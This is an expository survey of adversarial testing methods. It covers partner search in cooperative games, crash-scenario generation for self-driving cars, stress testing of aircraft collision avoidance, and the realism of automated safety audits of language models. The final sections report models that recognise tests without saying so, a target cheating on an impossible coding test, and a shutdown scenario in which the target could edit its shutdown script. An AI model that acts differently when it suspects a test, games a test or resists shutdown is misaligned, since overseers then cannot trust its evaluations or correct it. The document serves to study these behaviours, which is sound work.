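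At the end, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the adversary. The adversary also trains briefly with the tested agent, so that a low score does not just reflect unfamiliarity with that agent. Adding manipulators made training about three times slower in one comparison, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the resulting partners are always rational.

In Overcooked's Cramped Room, pairs of cooks from CoMeDi scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. The cross-play score was low because cooks blocked the plate dispenser so that their partners could not finish a dish. Pairs trained with the new method scored 240 in both. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very few genuinely different strategies.

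Another of their experiments suggests that this conclusion is too strong. They took an agent that scored 240 in self-play in the same kitchen and searched for a rational partner with which it would score poorly. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks circling clockwise. The partner circled the other way, each cook waited for the other to move aside, and the score fell to 4.6. Incompatible habits therefore exist in this kitchen, and the cross-play score of 240 more likely means that the new agents had learned to adapt to them. It is also fair to count this failure against the agent, since a human cook would probably have stepped aside.

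Lauffer and colleagues also tried rational adversaries in the coin game, some minimising the agent's score and others maximising its regret. The table gives scores for four of the seven agents.

| How the tested agent trained | Score in training | Any partner, lowest score | Rational partner, lowest score | Rational partner, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
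| In a varied set of rational agents | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against rational score-minimisers | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational regret-maximisers | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Only the adversary that combined rationality with regret clearly separated the fragile agents from the robust ones. The rational score-minimiser should have found a partner that reduced the self-play agent's score to 0.16 or lower, because such a partner evidently existed. The partner it found only reduced the score to 0.96, so its search must have missed the more damaging one.

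### Partners that are competent

Wang and colleagues limit the adversary in a different way. They call a partner competent if the best response to it scores at least K. Maximising regret does not guarantee competence, as they show with another small game. The agent scores 5 with a generous partner whatever it does, but with a stingy partner it scores 1 for one action and 0 for the other. An agent that chooses at random has no regret with the generous partner and an average regret of 0.5 with the stingy one, so the adversary picks the stingy partner, with whom no agent can score more than 1.

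The remedy is to reward the adversary for competence as well, by having it maximise

regret + λ × V(partner, best response)

where λ is the competence weight. Suppose the highest score any partner allows is 100, and the lowest score any partner can inflict on the tested agent is 0. A partner who allows 100 is worth at least 100λ to the adversary, since regret is never negative. A partner who allows only V is worth at most V + λV. The adversary will choose the less competent partner only if (1 + λ)V is at least 100λ, so the chosen partner always satisfies

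V ≥ 100 × λ / (1 + λ).

A weight of 1 guarantees a possible score of 50, and a weight of 9 guarantees 90. A tester who requires 80 needs a weight of at least 4. The general rule is

λ ≥ (K − lowest score) / (highest score − K)

so the necessary weight grows without limit as K approaches the highest score. The guarantee assumes that the adversary really finds the maximum. In practice, 2 of 30 partners that ROTATE produced for the foraging game just stood idle.

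The cook with the plate satisfies this rule because he scores 100 with his accomplice. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The robot's best-response partner keeps its distance, so the robot is competent at the start of the game, but once it has stopped, nobody can finish a dish. Wang and colleagues would call the stop sabotage only if the adversary's objective rewards it, as when the robot has learned to stop because blocking the tested agent raises regret without any penalty. The stop might instead be a safety feature.

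ROTATE therefore requires competence in every situation that arises in training, not only at the start. The tested agent and the partner play together until a random moment, when the best response replaces the agent. The partner is rewarded for the score from then on, which it cannot earn if it has already blocked the kitchen. ROTATE also makes the opposite switch, replacing the best response with the tested agent and rewarding the partner if the agent then does badly. An opening signal is of little use here because the best response has already given it before the agent takes over.

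Wang and colleagues tested this in a game of up to five rounds, in which both players choose H, T or S each round. H and T can lead to cooperative outcomes, while choosing S loses a point and ends the game. Partners that maximised regret from the start of the game chose S almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. With a competence weight of 5, and competence also measured only from the start, partners still chose S with an average probability of 0.21. When the algorithm measured competence in every situation, a weight of 3 on the situations that arose with the tested agent reduced that probability to zero.

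The difference was smaller in the kitchens and the foraging game, where competence at the start was often enough to curb sabotage. More competence did not always help. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents that trained with intermediate weights did best with new partners, probably because they had little to learn from very cooperative ones. Intermediate weights also worked best in two other kitchens, but higher weights worked better in the foraging game and the remaining two kitchens. These results are about training, so they do not show which weight would make the best test.

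### Rational, competent or both

Neither constraint implies the other. The cook with the plate is rational because he plays perfectly with his accomplice, and a best response can do anything in situations that never come up between them. Lauffer and colleagues saw no such behavior in their rational partners, but their definition allows it. In their first matrix game, a partner who plays D is competent by most standards, since a score of 0.9 out of 1 is still possible, but is not rational, because D is not a best response to anything.

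| Partner | Best response to someone? | Competent at the start? | Competent in every situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner all game | No | No | No |
| Wrecks the game if nobody picks up the plate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plays D when C is always slightly better | No | Yes | Yes |
| Circles the other way but can work with anyone who steps aside | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Competence seems the better standard for a test that should predict how an agent will do with people. Rationality would exclude a beginner who burns every fifth soup, because that is not a best response to any partner, but an agent in a real kitchen will meet many beginners. Rationality does not require the tester to choose a threshold, and it suits tests with other well-trained agents. Either rule can exclude partners that exist. The robot with the safety stop, for example, fails the stricter version of competence. GOAT,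 the algorithm by Chaudhary and colleagues, uses neither rule and limits the search to partners that its generative model can produce.

### Choosing the partners and scoring the agent

Some regret is unavoidable, so a tester should not treat all of it as a fault. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that chooses at random has a regret of 0.5 with each partner, and no agent can do better in the worst case. If the task lasted ten rounds, a good agent could learn its partner's habit from the first round and average 9.5 successes out of 10. Longer tests therefore make it easier to tell bad luck from a failure to adapt.

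Wang and colleagues judge agents using partners that were not generated by ROTATE's own adversary. For each task they assembled 9 to 13 partners from three sources: agents trained in the standard way with different random starts and rewards, agents from an earlier method for generating incompatible partners, and hand-written programs. They removed candidates that added no variety. Each agent played 64 games with every partner, and they measured its score as a share of the best score achieved with that partner. They raised that best score if another agent later beat it.

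ROTATE's agents had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. But with the hardest partner in each task, they reached only 34 to 79 percent of the best known score. The choice of test partners also affects the ranking. One rival method trains agents with partners produced by standard training. Its agents did particularly well with test partners of that kind and worse with many of the others.

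Estimates of the best possible score can be well below the true value. Wang and colleagues checked five of ROTATE's partners in Counter Circuit by training new best responses for twice as long. For one partner the score rose from 113 to 137, but for another it fell from 178 to 149. Relying on a single estimate could have understated the regret by more than 20 points in either case, so it makes sense to train several best responses and use the highest score.

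They also checked for secret signals by replacing some of the best response's moves with random ones. If a partner depended on a signal, the score would collapse once the noise garbled it. In Counter Circuit the score declined gradually, from 141 with no random moves to 136 with 20 percent and 102 with 50 percent. Testers could easily run this check on partners from any source.

### Language models as partners

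Work from 2026 applies some of these ideas to language models. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train each agent against an adversary that starts from its real partner's behaviour and pays a penalty for departing from it. The agent's score in the worst case is

min over p of [ U(agent, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, q) ]

where q is the real partner's policy, p is the adversary's version of it, and KL is the relative entropy that Breuer and Csiszár used to limit how far a distribution could stray from a bank's best guess. A higher τ makes departures cheaper. If a partner helps 90 percent of the time and its help is worth one point, the adversary's version helps 77 percent of the time when τ is 1 and almost never when τ is 10. Staying close to a real partner therefore rules out a refusal to cooperate only if the penalty is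 strong enough.

A partner who stops helping can still expose a real fault if the agent could have done the work alone. In a version of Overcooked where cooks lose points for each move, standard training produced a free rider in all 30 runs, with one cook avoiding movement while the other did the work. When agents trained against Qu and colleagues' adversary, both contributed. Regret would also count free riding as a fault, because the best response to an idle partner in that kitchen is to cook.

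Qu and colleagues then trained small language models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems by debating in pairs. Each model has to keep a correct answer when its partner argues for a wrong one, and give up a wrong answer when its partner is right. In all six pairings of different models, the method raised the share of problems on which both models ended with the correct answer by 1.71 to 13.81 percentage points compared with standard training. When the partner had not been trained for the task, the models' own accuracy rose by up to 8.49 points.

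*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with ordinary partners. In each of 100 scenarios, two models represent different owners, such as two companies that need to agree on a schedule, and each has information it must not reveal. A pair succeeds if it completes the task and keeps both owners' secrets. The table shows how often each pair succeeded. All of these models have since been superseded.

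| Model that starts the conversation | With GPT-5.1 | With Claude 4.5 Sonnet | With Llama 3.3 70B | With Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 56% | 47% | 60% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 30% | 18% | 11% | 15% |

Park and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the model that starts the conversation than on its partner, and the regret figures support this. Llama succeeded only 6 percent of the time with its own copy, while GPT-5.1 succeeded 60 percent of the time with the same partner, so Llama's regret as the starting model was at least 54 points. With GPT-5.1 as the partner, Llama's regret was at least 13 points.

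Models in these conversations seldom failed by refusing to cooperate. About three quarters of the worst privacy breaches came in a model's first three turns. In a sample of failed tasks, 41 percent failed because a model invented details instead of admitting that it could not share the real ones. A tester could look for partners that bring out these faults more often, for example by pressing for details early. The search would need a limit like those for the cooks, since a partner that gave away its owner's secrets would make every pair fail.

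## Using a generative model to keep hard cases plausible

Rationality and competence are rules that someone has to state before the search begins. A tester can also let examples do the work of rules. The tester collects records of acceptable behaviour, trains a generative model on them, and then freezes the model so that nothing in it changes any more. The adversary may choose only among the things the model can produce. If G is the frozen model and z is a list of numbers from its latent space, the task is to

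maximise L(G(z)) over all lists z that the model would ordinarily use.

L is severity, as before. The condition at the end of that line is easy to neglect, but a frozen model guarantees little without it.

### Finding partners in a latent space

Chaudhary and colleagues trained the simulated cooks behind GOAT with a reward for acting differently from one another, then recorded 100,000 games between them. From these games they trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a recorded game into a list of 16 numbers, and the decoder has to predict from that list, and from the game so far, what the cook will do next. Training maximises

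accuracy of the predicted actions − β × KL(the encoder's lists, a standard bell curve)

where KL is relative entropy and β is a weight. Without the second term, the encoder could scatter its lists anywhere and leave empty space between them. The term packs them around zero, so that a list drawn at random from the bell curve will usually decode into a cook who plays somewhat like the recorded ones.

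After freezing the decoder, Chaudhary and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. The adversary, a small neural network, receives a random list and turns it into a different one.
2. The decoder turns the new list into a partner.
3. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the agent.
4. The adversary learns to increase the gap between the two scores, and the agent learns to close it.

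The gap is an estimate of regret that uses the copy in place of the best response, but the copy can be a poor substitute. For example, a cook who only loads onions into the pot will deliver no soup when paired with a copy, because neither of them serves it. Paired with a partner who serves, the same cook will help deliver plenty. The estimated regret for this cook is never above zero, so the adversary has no reason to pick it, even if the agent works badly with it.

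In the study with human partners, each of the 40 participants played six rounds with six agents in random order, one from GOAT and five from rival methods. GOAT's 38 percent lead came in the harder kitchen. In the other kitchen, the difference was not significant, perhaps because the best agents were already close to the maximum.

The scores deserve more trust than the significance tests. One comparison with a rival has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hardly possible with 40 people who each played an agent once. The tests probably treated many observations from the same game as independent.

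### Can a frozen model produce sabotage?

Chaudhary and colleagues' own comparison counts against their claim that a model trained only on cooperative games is "not capable of simulating self-sabotage". An adversary rewarded only for low scores settled on a single region of that frozen model's latent space, and the model then produced a cook who stood still in a corner. This was sabotage, since the reward favoured a partner with whom nobody could score.

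The paper concedes that some of the model's partners may be unproductive. In slides for a 2026 conference, Chaudhary and colleagues credit the lack of sabotage to regret. That seems the better explanation, because the adversary gets no regret from an idle cook.

A model trained on games in which everyone cooperates could still learn to stand idle, because cooperative cooks sometimes stand still, for example while the soup cooks. If the decoder extends such a pause over a whole game, it produces a useless partner, even though each moment resembles something in the data. The idling could also occur because the adversary chose a list unlike any the decoder was trained on.

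Freezing the model does not prevent that. With 16 numbers, ordinary lists are about 4 away from the list of all zeros, and 99 percent are within 5.7. Further out, the decoder still produces actions, but its training does not constrain what kind of cook results.

GOAT restrains the adversary with hard limits on its lists and a penalty of 0.1 times their relative entropy from the bell curve. If the adversary moves its average list away from zero without changing the spread, the penalty is 0.05 times the squared distance, which is 0.8 at a distance of 4 and 20 at a distance of 20. A soup usually earns 20 points in Overcooked, so if the algorithm measures regret in those points, the adversary gains by moving a distance of 20 whenever that adds more than one soup's worth of regret.

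The hard limits may be loose as well. The paper's settings include an unexplained "mean scaling" of 60. If this is the limit on each number's average, the adversary can set a number to 60, even though ordinary samples almost never exceed 4. A plot shows the chosen lists spread across the cloud of ordinary samples at first and later moving from region to region, but it doesn't show how many stayed inside the cloud.

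Chaudhary and colleagues inspected a model's output in a much smaller case, a one-move game with two latent numbers. The model produced only the cooperative choices it had learned from. A kitchen game can play out in far too many ways for the same inspection. A tester who wanted to use GOAT's partners could instead measure how far each chosen list of latent numbers lies from zero, discard those beyond 5.7, and see whether regret stays high for the rest.

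### Traffic models that have never seen a crash

Researchers who test self-driving cars had used latent-space search some years earlier. STRIVE, a method introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021), starts with eight seconds of recorded traffic. It keeps the first two seconds and searches for a different continuation in which the tested car crashes. Each vehicle has its own latent vector, which a variational autoencoder trained on real traffic turns into a path. The search penalizes vectors that are unlikely under the model.

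The recordings contained no collisions, so under a strong penalty the search had trouble making any vehicle hit the tested car. Rempe and colleagues therefore almost removed the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting it. This left the attacker bound by little more than the physics of steering and acceleration, while the other vehicles still had to drive like real traffic. The learned standard of plausibility is therefore weakest for the attacker, whose behaviour most needs it. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) describe the same tension in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, where strict realism constraints can make an adversary less effective.

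STRIVE made a rule-based driving program crash in 27.4 percent of scenes, up from 1.2 percent. Rempe and colleagues then ran a second search for a path by which the tested car could have avoided each crash. They found one for 86.8 percent of the crashes and discarded the rest. Crashes from behind were the most likely to have no escape path, often because the driver behind was negligent.

The STRIVE paper tests what the traffic model contributed by comparing STRIVE with a search that used only vehicle physics and a few penalties. STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard and entered areas closed to traffic in 10.8 percent of cases, compared with 16.5 percent for the other search. Their behavior was also far more likely under the traffic model, but that comparison is partly circular because the same model had guided STRIVE's search.

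The crashes exposed a real flaw in the program, which could not change lanes. They were less useful for tuning it, because adding the hard scenes to the tuning data cut the crash rate in such scenes from 68.6 to 51.4 percent but raised it in ordinary traffic from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. Adding a second group of settings for dangerous moments removed most of this trade-off.

STRIVE's check for whether the car could escape is too generous. The search has access to all six seconds at once, so it can save the car by braking before the attacker has done anything unusual. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. A language model translates a description, such as a car cutting in too closely, into formal conditions, each specifying which vehicle may be moved to satisfy it. The method starts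 from ordinary traffic and makes the smallest change that satisfies the conditions. It fixes the attacker's path first, while the tested car drives as before, and then lets the car respond only once the attack is visible.

That order also prevents two odd results of optimising everything together. The tested car's safety conditions can push the attacker away and cancel the attack, or the attacker can follow the car as it tries to escape and cause a different accident. Zeng and colleagues' method produced valid scenarios at a rate 14 percentage points higher than that of a combined objective they had tuned for each scenario type. Given written descriptions, it found at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 crash types.

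In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked at how scenes begin. They found that the main car never moves in 20 percent of the recordings in a widely used dataset, and that 30 percent start with nobody within ten metres of it. An adversary can do little in such scenes. Their system, AdvScene, uses a diffusion model, which generates an example by transforming random noise in many small steps. They froze the parts that generate the streets and the other traffic, and trained only the part that inserts one extra vehicle. A penalty kept that part close to its original version.

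The table gives averages over 12 combinations of driving programs. A near-miss means the tested car came within three seconds of a collision at its closing speed.

| Source of the opening scene | Near-misses | All collisions | Collisions counted as the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 1.26% | 1.34% | 0.15% |
| Frozen model | 1.35% | 0.68% | 0.14% |
| Frozen model, tested car has over 25 metres to travel | 3.62% | 2.46% | 0.38% |
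| The same, with the trained adversary | 5.64% | 4.20% | 0.97% |
| SceneControl, which places a vehicle close by using fixed rules | 1.10% | 9.07% | 0.87% |

More than half of the rise in near-misses over the frozen model came from giving the tested car a destination, before Wu and colleagues trained any adversary. SceneControl caused the most collisions, but few were counted as the tested car's fault. The measure of fault is crude because it assigns fault to the tested car for any collision at its front while it is moving, which would include hitting a vehicle that had just cut in and braked.

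Wu and colleagues also tried drawing several ordinary scenes from the frozen model and keeping the worst. In the one combination they examined, the worst of about eight matched the trained adversary on near-misses and on collisions that were the tested car's fault. Picking the worst of eight can make any scene at most eight times as common as before, a guarantee the trained adversary lacks. A tester who can run the extra simulations may not need an adversary until failures become much rarer than these.

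### The likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing starts from failure, as a reverse stress test does for a bank, and searches for the most probable way a system could reach it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

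The adversary controls the chance events in a flight simulator, and its reward is

the sum over all steps of log p(what happens at that step)

with an unlimited penalty if the flight ends without a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the best-scoring flight is the most probable one that ends in failure. Suppose that two aircraft come too close either if a pilot twice ignores an instruction, with a probability of 1 in 10 each time, or if a sensor glitch occurs, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If everything else is equally likely, the search will report the pilot, because 1 in 100 is more likely than 1 in 1,000.

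In the aircraft study, the adversary only chooses the seeds for the simulator's random-number generators, so it can only cause events that the simulator could have produced by chance. The simulator serves the same purpose as GOAT's frozen decoder, but it also has explicit probabilities, so a tester can see how likely the simulator is to produce each failure.

The search found several categories of near-collision. The researchers reported them to the ACAS X team, and the results contributed to the system's certification. A variant of the search compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. If TCAS handles an encounter safely and ACAS X does not, the failure was evidently avoidable, so TCAS serves as the baseline, as a best response does in measuring regret. More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applied the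 method to systems at sea.

As with the biased coin, the most probable path may not belong to the most probable kind of failure. Suppose one kind of failure can happen in only one way, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another can happen in a thousand ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The search would report the first, although the second is ten times as likely. To decide which failures to fix first, a tester should collect many failing paths and add up the probabilities for each kind of failure.

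### Prompts that an ordinary user might write

A tester can filter text by likelihood because a language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long messages. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, a ten-word message has a probability of 20⁻¹⁰ and a hundred-word message 20⁻¹⁰⁰, though the second is no odder than the first. Testers therefore usually average the log probabilities of the words and reject messages whose average is too low. Researchers who study hostile prompts use likelihood thresholds to exclude text that no person would write.

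The model's training text determines which cases the filter lets through. A model trained on general English prose assigns a higher probability to an encyclopedia paragraph than to a hurried message full of misspellings, even though a shopping assistant's customers often send such messages and hardly ever send encyclopedia paragraphs. A model trained on users' messages would better estimate how likely customers are to send each.

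In 2025 the research organisation Transluce searched for prompts that an ordinary user might write and that lead a language model into strange or harmful behaviour. Such behaviour can be too rare to show up in a sample. If a model responds badly to a prompt once in 10,000 times, a tester who collects 100 responses has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a bad one. Without seeing one, the tester cannot tell a promising prompt from a useless one.

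Transluce's solution was a propensity bound, a figure that the true rate cannot be below. A second model writes responses that show the behaviour, and the tester checks how likely the tested model would have been to write them itself:

log(true rate) ≥ average of [log p(response) − log q(response)]

Here p is the response's probability under the tested model and q is its probability under the second model. For example, the tested model might have three bad responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 4, 4 and 2 in 100,000, so the true rate is 10 in 100,000. If the second model produces only the first two, each half the time, the bound is 0.00004 divided by 0.5, or 8 in 100,000. The search can improve a prompt by raising this bound, even before anyone has seen the tested model misbehave.

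The bound describes how often the model misbehaves once it has received the prompt, but not how often users send such a prompt. A developer needs both rates to estimate how often the behaviour will occur. Suppose one user in a million would write a prompt that always produces a bad response, and one in a hundred would write a prompt that produces a bad response once in 10,000 times. The two prompts would lead to equally many bad responses, but a test that reports only how often each prompt produces one would make the first look far worse.

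### Partners described in words

A tester can't tell from a list of 16 numbers what kind of cook it represents. PopGen, the method in *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), starts instead from descriptions of how someone might play. A language model is given an account of the game and generates these descriptions, such as loading onions and leaving everything else to the partner. It generates about twice as many as the researchers need, with an estimated probability for each, and a second request merges them into the best ones.

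To measure quality, another language model scores each description out of five for realism (whether a real player might plausibly play this way), relevance to the game and specificity. In a comparison of ways to generate 30 descriptions, those requested one at a time scored 14.45 out of 15 but were much alike. PopGen's were 63 percent more varied by the paper's measure and scored 12.74. Greater variety tends to lower quality somewhat, just as making a test more severe often makes it less plausible.

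Next, a language model turns each description into a short program that plays the game. A vision model judges from sample games whether the program behaves as described, and an advisor model suggests corrections for the next attempt. After up to five attempts, the programs followed their descriptions in 66 percent of new games. The realism grade therefore applies to the description, which the actual partner does not follow in about a third of games.

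Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with these partners, then tested the agents with four hand-written partners per task, which the language models had never seen. The table gives each method's average score with the worst of the four. In the rendezvous task, two players must meet at the same landmark. In the hunting task, they can catch rabbits alone or stags together.

| Partners used in training | Rendezvous (maximum 2) | Foraging (maximum 1) | Hunting | Overcooked |
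|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| Agents rewarded for acting differently | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Self-play agents and their earlier versions | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |

PopGen comes first in all four tasks, but only its lead in the hunting task is clear. In the rendezvous and foraging tasks, its lead over the runner-up is well within the variation between runs. In Overcooked, PopGen's worst-case score varied so much over five runs (a standard deviation of 44.6) that some of its agents must have done almost as badly as those from the other methods. CoMeDi's agents also did better than PopGen's with the two test partners that serve soup but never fetch onions.

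A further experiment in Overcooked gives better evidence that variety matters. When Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with only one or two behaviours, every agent failed almost completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average worst-case score rose sharply, to as much as 39.

These results concern training, and Teiletche and colleagues have not tested their agents with people. But descriptions would clearly be useful in evaluation too. A developer can act on a finding such as "The agent fails with cooks who load the pot and never serve", and a critic can dispute it. Descriptions can also include partners that no dataset contains, and specialists that GOAT's regret measure would miss. The drawback is that the evaluation relies on a language model's idea of a realistic player instead of evidence about real ones.

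### What the model leaves out

With a generative model, cases count as plausible if they resemble what is common in its training data, which may come from an unrepresentative source. GOAT's decoder learned from simulated cooks, so its partners are plausible as simulated cooks, but people might hesitate, forget the soup or lose patience. The search cannot find an agent's weakness with partners like that unless some of the simulated cooks happened to behave similarly. Chaudhary and colleagues warn that the method depends on having enough data, since a model trained on too few examples will mostly repeat them.

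A gap in the training data is particularly hard to notice when the tested system shares it. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses one pretrained model both to drive a car and to generate hostile traffic, but in its tests of hostile traffic, a separate program drives the tested car. If a developer used the model in both roles at once, the car would never have learned to handle a manoeuvre missing from the training data, and the adversary would be unlikely to try it.

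Models can also generate cases that could not occur in their training data. For example, a model that averages a driver who passes an obstacle on the left with one who passes it on the right produces a driver who goes straight into it. AdvScene's generator learned from real streets, where no two vehicles occupy the same spot, yet its rate of vehicles colliding at the start of a scene was 8.9 percent, even before any adversarial training. Checks that do not rely on the model, such as whether vehicles overlap or whether a partner can finish a soup with anyone, will catch many of these cases. They are less help when the model blends behaviors into one that breaks no rule but that no person would ever show.

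The opposite mistake is to throw out rare cases that are real. Filters tend to favour ordinary cases, and stricter filters may do so more. When PopGen generated four times as many descriptions as it needed, rather than twice as many, the final selection was slightly less varied. Teiletche and colleagues suspect that a larger pool lets the language model discard unusual behaviours in favour of safe ones. However, two other versions of the method showed little or no loss of variety.

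A tester can check for this by keeping some real accidents or complaints out of the training data, then seeing whether the frozen model can reproduce them and whether the filter would let them through. If the filter rejects many of them, the plausibility region is too small, however realistic its contents look. A region that passes could still exclude accidents of kinds that have not happened yet, so it makes sense to keep a few human-written scenarios that can be defended by argument, as the supervisor in 2019 could have defended a pandemic scenario.

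## Measuring how realistic a language-model safety test is

Testers can check the realism of an automated audit by asking a language model whether the transcript looks real. Flaws can appear in many places because the auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the output of every command the target runs. A single implausible file or error message can reveal that the scenario is a test.

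Researchers have measured realism in three main ways. They count how often the target's output describes the situation as a test, use a judge model to rate a transcript's realism from 0 to 10, or show a judge a test and a real record and have it identify which is which.

### What the target says

A judge can count how often a target voices suspicion by searching its answers and visible reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute study that did this with models meant to believe they were research assistants inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility,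 but this is weak evidence that it suspected nothing, because the researchers could not read its reasoning.

The auditor can also distort the count. Petri lets the auditor roll a conversation back and try again, which it often does after the target voices suspicion. A tester who reads only the last branch will miss the suspicion that caused the retry. Souly and colleagues therefore report suspicion separately for the last branch, for any branch, and as an average over branches.

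A more serious weakness is that models can recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity they could read. In every model, they found a direction in that activity that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt looks more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which prompts would draw a remark (the correlation was below 0.19 in every model). Some of the signal may reflect the kind of question, since the tests were honesty questions and the real prompts came from chat logs.

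A newer model can be better at recognising tests yet mention them less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations in 80 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the model before it. However, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent for the earlier model. Someone who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the tests were becoming more convincing. Not all newer models mention testing less, as Anthropic reported significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

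A developer can examine its own model's internals for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such a measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2, which scored 6 or more out of 10 for internal awareness in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Transcripts in which the model recognised the test but acted no differently score lower, so the 43 percent figure does not measure how often the model recognised the test.

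### Rating one transcript at a time

A judge model can rate how realistic a single transcript is without relying on the target model to say that it suspects a test. Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate whether each transcript's main purpose was to test the model or to help a real user, on a scale from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The judge sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, which makes it hard to tell whether a small change to an audit has made it more realistic.

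The wording of the question also matters. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 746 transcripts to 12 judges and asked several either-or questions about each one. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 percent of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89 percent when asked where they came from. Questions that work well for one model can also work poorly for another. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set could understate a judge's ability by up to 0.08 AUROC, so they chose questions for each judge separately.

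With those questions, the judges reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. Li and colleagues prefer this measure to a plain percentage because a question that mentions evaluation may itself lead judges to score transcripts as more likely to be tests. The AUROC stays the same if the question raises every transcript's score equally, but it is still biased if the question raises scores more for strange real conversations than for ordinary ones. It is also not established that judges answer such questions honestly.

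### Picking the test out of a pair

The realism win rate avoids asking for a rating. The judge sees an audit transcript beside a record of real use and ranks them by realism, and the tester repeats this with many real records:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic / all pairs

At a win rate of 50 percent, the judge cannot tell the two items in a pair apart. If the judge always chose between them according to the scores it gave each one separately, the win rate would be one minus the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.89 would correspond to a win rate of 11 percent. Each pair has a known right answer, whereas a tester who counts how often a model says it suspects a test needs people to check what the judge has flagged.

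Kissane and colleagues used the measure to test whether real materials make audits more convincing. They ran ten audits on each of five versions of the debugging task with an impossible test, each version set in a different kind of software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The judge compared every audit with 25 coding sessions from the first author's work. In standard Petri audits, where the auditor invents everything, the average win rate was 4.6 percent. When the auditor could copy or adapt real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8 percent.

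The judge's written reasoning suggests why real materials helped. With them, it mentioned a "too clean" transcript much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure somewhat less often. It mentioned inconsistent command results slightly more often, probably because a complicated codebase is harder for an auditor to keep track of. Codebases less relevant to the task helped almost as much. But in a similar experiment with tests of flattery in ordinary chat, giving the auditor real user messages as examples brought no substantial improvement.

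The target's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Sonnet 4.5 may behave the same whether or not a test looks real, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise, since the judge was right in two thirds of pairs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

### Clues in the task and clues in the simulation

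Real materials helped much less in a scenario about shutdown. The target, this time Claude Sonnet 4, worked through a list of small programming jobs until it received an alert that a new model would replace it and all progress would be lost. The target could edit the shutdown script. Even with real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the seed instruction to have the target build part of a machine-learning research project. The rewrite alone raised the rate to 15.0 percent, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3 percent.

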